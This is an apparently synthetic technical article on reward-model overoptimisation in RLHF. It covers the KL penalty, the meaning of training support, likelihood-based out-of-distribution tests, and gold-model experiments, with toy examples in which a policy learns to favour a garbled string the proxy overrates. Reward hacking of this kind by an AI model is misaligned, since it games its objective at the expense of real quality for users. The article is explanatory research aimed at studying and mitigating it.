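# Keeping a fine-tuned language model inside the training support of its reward model

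## How fine-tuning leaves the text a reward model was trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers first collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. This last stage can run for a long time because scoring an answer takes no human labour. But the reward model was trained on a limited collection of text, and after enough optimisation the language model produces answers unlike anything in it. A high score for these answers may have little to do with their quality.

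Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists what happens in bad cases when fine-tuning moves a model away from the text its reward model was trained on: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. The usual remedy is to penalize answers to which a frozen copy of an earlier model assigns low probability.

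### The probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, is therefore a product:

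π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

These products are tiny even for ordinary text. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had probability 0.5 would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Programmers therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. One very unlikely token makes the whole response unlikely, since a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor.

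Lambert gives a short piece of code for comparing the policy with the frozen model on the same response. The policy generates the response, and both models then process the finished text once. For each model, the code sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in the response, then subtracts the frozen model's sum from the policy's. The result is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the density ratio (the policy's probability of the response divided by the frozen model's). It is positive when training has made the response more likely. Averaging the log-ratio over many of the policy's own responses gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

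### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. Its training data consist of prompts, each with a response that the labeller preferred, y⁺, and one that the labeller rejected, y⁻. Bradley and Terry supplied the statistical model in 1952: the probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training minimises the average of

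loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses have the same score, the labeller has a 50% chance of preferring the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and researchers set the zero point by convention.

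The reward model's loss has terms only for the pairs in its dataset. The network scores other kinds of text by extrapolating from those pairs. These scores may be sensible, and often are for text that resembles the training data, but the loss does not penalize them when they are wrong.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its objective. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more probable. The updated policy then responds to the next batch. In the basic version of this loop, nobody collects new preference labels during training, so the reward model stays fixed while the text it scores changes.

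### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

The pipeline involves three distributions over text, and much of the confusion in the literature about "staying close" comes from treating two of them as one.

The reward training distribution covers the prompts and responses that developers used to train the reward model, so it determines where the model's scores are supported by evidence. The reference model is a frozen network whose probabilities developers compare with the policy's. Lambert notes that it is usually the instruction-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, but can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The current policy is the only one of the three that changes during training. In the usual setup, it starts out identical to the reference model.

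Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, explicitly distinguish the reward model's training data from the text it scores during fine-tuning. Each training example has a prompt from a labelling distribution ρ_label and a response from π_ref. During fine-tuning, the prompts come from a possibly different distribution ρ and the responses come from the policy π. In their theory, π_ref is both the reference model and the source of the responses that labellers judged. They acknowledge that in practice those responses can come from several models, so they let π_ref stand for the whole mixture. This simplifies the mathematics, but a single frozen checkpoint loaded as the reference is not that mixture.

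The reward training distribution matches the reference model's outputs when developers sample the responses for labelling from the model they later freeze as the reference, on the same kind of prompts, as laboratory studies often do. The two differ when the preference data date from an earlier model, when several models contributed answers, or when someone replaces the reference with a newer checkpoint but keeps the old reward model. The prompts can differ too. If labellers mostly compared emails and recipes, and reinforcement learning then runs mostly on programming questions, the policy's first responses lie outside the reward training distribution even before any training update.

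A mismatch between what the reference model writes and what the reward model was trained on causes two problems. Text that is ordinary for the reference model can be unfamiliar to the reward model, so staying close to the reference doesn't ensure that the rewards are reliable. The preference data may also contain many good answers that the reference model would rarely write, and a rule that holds the policy near the reference blocks them needlessly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) emphasize the second problem in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that methods that measure distance from the initial model don't account for where the reward model is reliable, so they search too conservatively around the starting point.

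### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. Overoptimisation, which many authors also call reward hacking, is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task, because an overoptimised policy can score well on fresh prompts too. Lambert gives examples of how a policy can become better at the proxy, such as confident verbosity that scores well without helping anyone, or the repetition of rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk of the reward model.

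Measuring the true reward throughout a training run would take a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this with a design that most later studies have copied. It treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao et al. held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its output with the gold model. Because the labelled pairs came from the policy's own responses, the proxies' training distribution roughly matched the reference model's at the start.

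They optimised against the proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights. It samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the curves were

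best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − c·log d)

The constant a sets how quickly optimisation helps, and c sets how soon further optimisation starts to do harm. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2c) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/c − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, so the test checked a prediction beyond the data used to choose the formula. As they point out, the formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

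The decline came steadily later as the proxies grew larger. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner.

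Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so they warn against comparing methods by their KL divergence. A policy can diverge a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially with little divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the policy's samples leaving the reward model's training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score length itself, and continue to do so far beyond the point where extra length helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy can't explain the measured fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, picking high proxy scores would select partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion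 to the two variances. With equal variances, an extra 2 points of proxy reward would bring 1 point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall.

This explanation is an inference from the shape of the curves, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall. Dai and colleagues later tested the explanation more directly and found that a proxy agreed with its gold model much less often on responses containing tokens the reward data did not support.

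A weakness of the gold design is that the gold model is itself a reward model, and its errors may resemble those of a proxy from the same family. The design also can't measure the gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues list both limits, and add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for systems that can.

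They also calculated how much fresh labels would help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model on new comparisons at each step. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, the final gold reward rises by c·d·log k. The reward model's training distribution would then follow the policy, so the policy would not have to stay near a fixed distribution. This requires k rounds of labelling, and the assumptions must fail for large enough k.

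### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these algorithms too. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policy can still find other exploits when a known one is removed.

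The effect of the amount of preference data remained unclear for longer. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, a KL budget of K nats, and p for the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that no procedure can gain more than

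s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The bound combines two arguments. First, a policy that has moved only K nats from a reference model that ignores reward can raise expected reward by at most s·√(2K), however much information was used to train it. This explains the square-root rise in the older curves. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, under independence, give no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only with √(log n).

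If this is right, the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, and doubling the attainable gain would take roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons. But the independence assumption is severe, because a reward model is meant to generalise from labelled responses to similar ones. The fraction p is a rough stand-in for this generalisation.

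The experiments give the rule decent support. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n selection, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit very slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish the two. The square root's advantage is clearer for the larger proxies.

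Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and never trained a policy. They selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written, at most 8,192 for each prompt. Their optimised policies therefore could not produce a response that the reference model had not written, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning can.

### An example with three responses

A toy case with one prompt and only three possible responses shows the mechanism and is small enough to check by hand.

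| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Better answer | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Garbled string | 0.0001 | 10 | −5 |

The proxy gives the two readable answers exactly the right scores, but its score for the third, the garbled string, is badly wrong. This error is plausible because if labellers judged 300 pairs sampled from the reference model, there would be a 94% chance that none of the 600 responses was the garbled string. In that case, no term in the Bradley–Terry loss would lower the string's score, and a validation set of similar size would probably not reveal the error either.

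Best-of-n sampling on this table, with the proxy choosing, reproduces the rise and fall in miniature:

| n | Chance of picking the garbled string | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.69 | −2.79 |

Up to about n = 50, the selection finds the better answer almost every time. Past that point, there is almost no improvement left to find among the readable answers, and increasing n mainly raises the chance that the garbled string appears and is selected.

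Reinforcement learning on the proxy alone maximizes the average proxy reward, 0 · π(ordinary) + 1 · π(better) + 10 · π(garbled), where the three probabilities sum to one. The maximum puts all the probability on the garbled string, for a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5. The string's rarity under the reference model does not affect this maximum, because the reference probabilities do not appear in the sum.

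The string's rarity only delays its discovery. Training can't reinforce the string until the policy generates it, which takes 10,000 samples on average at the starting probability. When the string does come up, it scores 10 in a batch whose mean is between 0 and 1, so the update makes it more probable and the policy generates it again sooner.

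## What counts as inside the training support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. In the three-response example, the garbled string had a reference probability of 0.0001, so by this definition it lies inside the support of the reference model. Dai and colleagues start from the same definition and apply it one token at a time. A token a has support if b(a | s) > 0, where b(a | s) is the probability that the next token in the reward training data is a, given the prompt and the tokens so far, s. A response has support if all of its tokens do.

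### Why strict support excludes nothing

The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns a raw score zₐ for each token a into a probability:

p(a | s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_c), with the sum over every token c in the vocabulary

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability in every context, and so does every string of tokens. If researchers estimate b with such a model, pages of random characters count as supported.

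By contrast, requiring an exact match in the reward data is too strict. Almost no new 200-token answer appears there word for word, so this rule would exclude nearly everything, even an answer that differs from a labelled one by a comma. A usable definition has to fall between these two.

Strict support still matters in the theory. Tang and colleagues assume absolute continuity, which means that the policy gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the reward training distribution. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), explains why such an assumption is necessary. The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the policy can take even one step that has zero probability under the data distribution, one factor divides by zero and the ratio for the whole sequence is undefined.

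A softmax prevents the division by zero, but the ratio can still be enormous, which Chen and colleagues call thin overlap. They show that if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the mean square of the sequence's ratio is the one-step mean square raised to the number of steps. If the mean square is 1.01 per token, it grows to 1.1 over a 10-token answer and to about 145 over a 500-token answer.

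### Thresholds and averages

The simplest substitute is a token-level threshold, under which a token has support if b(a | s) > ε for some small ε. Dai and colleagues set ε = 10⁻⁴ because they estimate b with a trained network and don't want its small errors to determine whether a token has support. In their tests, training went well with ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, but the policy improved more slowly at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. They suggest that the highest threshold rejected some acceptable tokens and the lowest let some unfamiliar ones through.

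Work on text generation offers some justification for a threshold. Many systems use truncation, which means they never sample tokens from the low-probability tail. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) interprets truncation as an attempt to recover a conservative estimate of the true distribution behind the training text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that a high enough threshold removes every token whose true probability is zero, provided the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ. The true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, so the model gives them at least exp(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for the impossible tokens, so any threshold at or above that value removes them.

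The guarantee is too weak to justify the thresholds people use. For δ = 0.1 it requires a threshold of about 0.095, which would remove many ordinary word choices. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ qualifies only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.01%, which is hard to believe of any language model. The choice of ε therefore rests mainly on experiments like those of Dai and colleagues.

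A threshold can also be relative. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes both ε-sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability, and min-p sampling, which keeps tokens with at least a given fraction of the most likely token's probability. When a story needs a name for its hero, the most likely name might have a probability of only 0.002. If the policy picks a name with probability 0.00005, that name fails a fixed threshold of 0.0001 but passes a relative threshold of 1%. After "The capital of France is", the right token might have probability 0.99, and a wrong city with probability 0.001 would pass the fixed threshold but fail the relative one.

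Another approach is to judge the response as a whole. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, if its density under the training distribution falls below a threshold. For text, the density of a sequence is its probability, which shrinks with length. A sensible 500-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −347 nats. Ten random tokens with probability 10⁻⁶ each have a log-probability of −138 nats, so any threshold that admits the answer also admits the random tokens.

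Dividing by the length solves this problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is 2 for the sensible answer and a million for the gibberish. But an average can hide a single strange token. If one of the 500 tokens had probability 10⁻⁸, the perplexity would rise only from 2.00 to 2.07. A token-level threshold would catch it.

Coverage can also be measured as an average over the whole policy. Tang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are rare in the reward model's training distribution. A policy can have good average coverage and still occasionally produce a very unusual response. The coefficient is therefore useful for proving theorems about average reward, but developers can't use it to identify which responses to distrust.

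### Low density, uncertain rewards and novelty

A response is novel if the reward dataset does not contain it. It has low density if the reward training distribution would rarely produce it. Its reward is uncertain if several reward models could fit the preference pairs equally well but disagree about its score. Reward uncertainty is the property that matters for overoptimisation, but penalties on improbable text measure density instead.

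A response often has one of these properties without the others. Nearly every long response is novel, so novelty alone is no reason to distrust a score. For example, an answer might repeat a customer's new 12-digit order number. If the model of the reward data treats each digit as a one-in-ten guess, the number has probability 10⁻¹², yet there is little reason to expect a reward model to score it differently from any other order number. Every digit also passes a token-level threshold of 10⁻⁴, so a token-level definition can count the answer as inside the support when a sequence-level definition does not.

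Rewards can also be uncertain for common text. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If labellers disagree about whether a style of joke is funny, a reward model may score such jokes inaccurately however many examples it is trained on. Tang and colleagues allow for such errors by assuming a bound on the reward model's average error over its training distribution, so it can still be wrong about individual responses.

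Low density is mainly a warning sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* cites earlier findings that low-probability tokens correlate with large epistemic uncertainty. Because this is only a correlation, some low-probability tokens may have little epistemic uncertainty, and some high-probability tokens may have a lot.

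### Four hard cases

Suppose a policy correctly proves a standard theorem using a construction that appears nowhere in the reward model's training data. The token that introduces the construction may have probability 10⁻⁵, while the algebra that follows may be predictable. A token-level threshold of 10⁻⁴ would reject the proof, even though its overall perplexity is ordinary. Whether rejection is right depends on what the reward model has learned. If it can check the algebra, its score may well be reliable. If it mostly learned what approved proofs look like, it might give similar scores to a correct unusual proof and a wrong one.

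If a model answers an English question in French, the first French word is very improbable, but later ones are not, because the answer is already in French. The token-level threshold therefore tends to reject the answer because of its first word or two, while the perplexity of a long answer hardly changes. If the question is also in French, even the first word is expected, so neither test rejects the answer. Yet if the reward model was trained only on English comparisons, those comparisons provide no more evidence about this answer than about the French answer to the English question.

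**A long ordinary answer.** Good writing contains occasional surprises, such as a surname or an unusual adjective. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary answers fall below the threshold, independently of one another. The chance that a 500-token answer contains at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary answers are rare and they occur independently, the rule "every token must pass" rejects about 39% of 500-token answers. It rejects 10% of 100-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers. To reject only 5% of 500-token answers, the rate of rare tokens would have to be about 0.01%. In practice, rare tokens tend to cluster, since a rare surname may take several of them, so fewer answers would contain one at the same overall rate. The rule would still reject longer answers more often.

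**A repetitive string.** Once a phrase has appeared a dozen times in a row, many language models assign very high probability to another repetition. If each of 500 tokens has probability 0.99, the string's log-probability is −5 nats, compared with −347 for the sensible answer above. It passes the token-level threshold and scores far better than normal text on both sequence-level measures. Lambert lists repeated text among the problems that arise when fine-tuning moves a model away from the reward data, so a test that counts it as inside the support has a serious gap.

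### Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar text

Researchers first studied this gap closely in image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that the likelihoods of deep generative models alone can't identify the training set or inputs like it. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to the photographed house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images more than their content. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, so simple images got high likelihoods whether or not they resembled the training data. Correcting for complexity made likelihood a much better test of that resemblance.

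Even under a perfect model of the data, samples need not come from where the density is highest, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 500 times, the most probable single sequence is 500 heads, with a log-probability of −53 nats, but a typical sequence has about 50 tails and a log-probability near −163. An observer who saw 500 heads should suspect a different coin. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether likelihoods are close to their usual values, and treat unusually high ones as suspicious too. This kind of test would reject the repetitive string, which a minimum-probability threshold would accept.

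The same problem occurs in language models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles, then gave it articles and conversations from elsewhere. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the perplexity of the model's output separated the two groups. This is the chance that a randomly chosen outside example has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen BBC one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure was 0.909 for informal stories from Reddit but 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means that more often than not the output had lower perplexity on the unfamiliar articles. One common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". For translation, the figure ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets.

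Ren and colleagues did much better with embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text internally. They averaged the vectors over each output, measured how far the average was from the vectors of the training summaries, and subtracted its distance from the vectors of a broad background collection. This raised the figure for CNN and Daily Mail to 0.958. But the same method scored 0.355 on a set of legal translations, perhaps because the legal texts shared so many words with the training data.

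Later studies mostly agree. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) compared common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and a simple cosine distance between embeddings did best. Hofmann and colleagues tested perplexity again on the same kind of summarisation model. It scored 0.417 on CNN and Daily Mail and an average of 0.638 over four outside datasets. Their own method, which learns which token embeddings to weight instead of averaging them equally, had a mean score of 0.964.

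Some evidence does support perplexity as a measure of how familiar text is from the whole pretraining corpus. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this with OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data. Perplexity was highly correlated with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in the data, and the study's conclusions stayed the same when it used those counts instead. But the preference data are a tiny and unusual part of a modern reward model's training data, so text can be familiar from pretraining and still be far from anything a labeller judged.

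A likelihood ratio can separate the two kinds of familiarity. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) compares a text's probability under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the pretrained model it came from, so text that is likely under both does not score higher just for being likely. For a reward model, the natural version would divide b by the probability under the pretrained network. The ratio in the KL penalty has the policy's probability in the numerator instead, so it does not directly measure similarity to the reward data.

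These experiments all test whether a method can tell where a text came from. A developer fine-tuning on a reward model's scores wants to know whether those scores are wrong, which can be measured more directly.

### Reward accuracy on unsupported responses

Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO with three random seeds and collected the responses the policy generated during training. They paired each response with one from the initial model for the same prompt. They then used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 57,000 preference pairs, to label the better response in each pair. They counted the proxy reward model as correct if it ranked the two responses in the same order, so random guessing would score about 50%.

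They then sorted the policy's responses by whether each contained at least one token that the reward data did not support. They define an unsupported token as one with b = 0, but their implementation uses a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

| Run | Accuracy, all tokens supported | Accuracy, some token unsupported | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.81 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.31 |
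| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.80 |

The proxy did about as well on supported responses as on its held-out test set. On unsupported responses, its advantage over guessing fell by more than half in two runs and by over 40% in the third. The proportion of unsupported responses also rose during training. The drop in accuracy is decent evidence that a very crude test, which counts a response as unsupported if it contains even one bad token, picks out responses on which the reward model is less reliable. But support doesn't guarantee reliability, since the proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

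The measurement doesn't show that the unsupported tokens caused the errors. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates. By then the proxy probably scored nearly every new response above the initial model's, because PPO trains for this. "Accuracy" would then be little more than the share of new responses that the gold model also scored higher, and that share falls during overoptimisation whatever the cause. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would help separate the two explanations, but the six accuracies are calculated over whole runs.

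Part of the gap may also come from the reward model handling long answers poorly. In the main experiments, PPO responses grew towards the maximum length of 512 tokens, and longer responses have more chances to contain a rare token, as the arithmetic for the long ordinary answer shows. The policy also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more frequent than the model's probabilities imply.

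A gold model's errors matter most for strange responses, because these may be as far from its training data as from the proxy's. Some disagreements between the two models may therefore be the gold model's mistakes, and when both make the same mistake, the proxy's answer would be counted as correct. Human judgements of a few hundred pairs from each group would show how much these errors matter.

### Unfamiliar prompts

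Because b is conditional on the prompt, the test measures whether a token is plausible given the prompt and the preceding text. This is why the French answer to a French question passed. Fluent answers to programming questions would also pass, even if labellers had only compared emails and recipes, because a network that learned to write code in pretraining assigns low probability to few of the tokens in a fluent program.

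Tang and colleagues' term for such a mismatch is prompt shift. They prove that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the policy's responses. The prompt factor is the root mean square of the ratio between the two prompt distributions, averaged over the labelling prompts. If 2% of the labelling prompts and 50% of the fine-tuning prompts concern programming, the ratio is 25 for programming and 0.51 for everything else, provided that the mix within each group stays the same. The prompt factor is then

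√(0.02 · 25² + 0.98 · 0.51²) ≈ 3.6

If the policy's responses still match those in the reward data, its factor is 1, so the theoretical limit on the reward error is 3.6 times as high even before the policy changes. If no labelling prompt concerned programming, the ratio would be undefined. Strict support can fail in this way because developers choose the prompts rather than sampling them from a softmax.

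Ren and colleagues measured unfamiliarity separately for inputs and outputs, and neither measure was always better. Input embeddings tended to work better for translation, and output embeddings for summarisation. The researchers suggest that a bad summary, with repeated or irrelevant text, looks very different from a good one. Checking the prompt would catch some cases that checking the response cannot, such as fluent answers to questions unlike any that labellers saw.

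Unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar prompts also call for different remedies. Developers can address unfamiliar responses by constraining the policy or collecting labels on its new responses. Constraining the policy does not change the prompt factor, however, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. Developers then have to label comparisons on the new prompts or leave those prompts out of fine-tuning.

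## The KL penalty and its weakness on rare responses

Most RLHF systems discourage unfamiliar text by charging the policy for responses that it writes more readily than the reference model does. The training reward for a prompt x and a response y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where β sets the price of each nat of log-ratio. The average deduction is β times the KL divergence, hence the name KL penalty. Lambert describes it as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. Many alternatives, he writes, have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

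### Origins

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adapted the penalty from earlier work on dialogue systems. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise articles. They wanted the penalty to reward variety and to keep the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In the style tasks, they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. A single coefficient had to serve all three purposes, and only the second concerns the reward model's training data.

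Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it, by at most 2% per step. The targets were 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for descriptiveness. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined the penalty with new labels, collected during training on the policy's latest outputs. These labels helped with summaries but made little difference to the style tasks. Labelling and training at the same time was awkward, so the paper recommended working in batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected labels in batches for Reddit summaries. Its labellers compared summaries from the current policy, the initial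 policy, human writers and various baselines, so the reward model's training data came from several sources rather than one reference model.

### The policy that maximises the objective

For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

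π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. When this expression replaces r in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. This optimum approaches the reference model as β grows, and concentrates all its probability on the highest-scoring response as β shrinks towards zero.

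Training moves the policy towards π* but may stop well short of it. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their policies had clearly lower reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though more training closed most of the gap.

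For any two responses, the formula implies

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, highlights the case where the reference model gives both outputs the same probability. The first term on the right is then zero, so the proxy reward alone determines which output is more likely under the policy. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, so does the policy, at every β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the reference model gives the worse response a much higher probability. The optimal policy can then also make that response more likely, even when the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

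### The three-response example under a KL penalty

Both difficulties affect the three-response example. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the better answer's weight by e, or about 2.7, and the garbled string's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| β | Ordinary | Better | Garbled | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0 |
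| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.07% | 0.13 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| 3.2 | 86.6% | 13.1% | 0.22% | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 76.7% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.84 | −0.169 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 6.61 | −3.18 | 5.39 |

The best choice, β ≈ 3.2, raises the true reward from 0.099 to 0.120. A policy that always gave the better answer would score 1. No value of β makes the better answer the most probable of the three. It becomes more probable than the ordinary answer only when β is below about 0.45, but the garbled string is more probable than both once β falls below about 1.10.

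A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. On the same table, the KL-penalised policy at β = 1.5 is only 0.4 nats from the reference model, but its true reward is negative. Best-of-n selection with n = 50 is about 2.3 nats away and reached a true reward of 0.96. Best-of-50 did better because it can't make any response more than 50 times as probable as before, while the KL-penalised policy makes the garbled string 670 times as probable.

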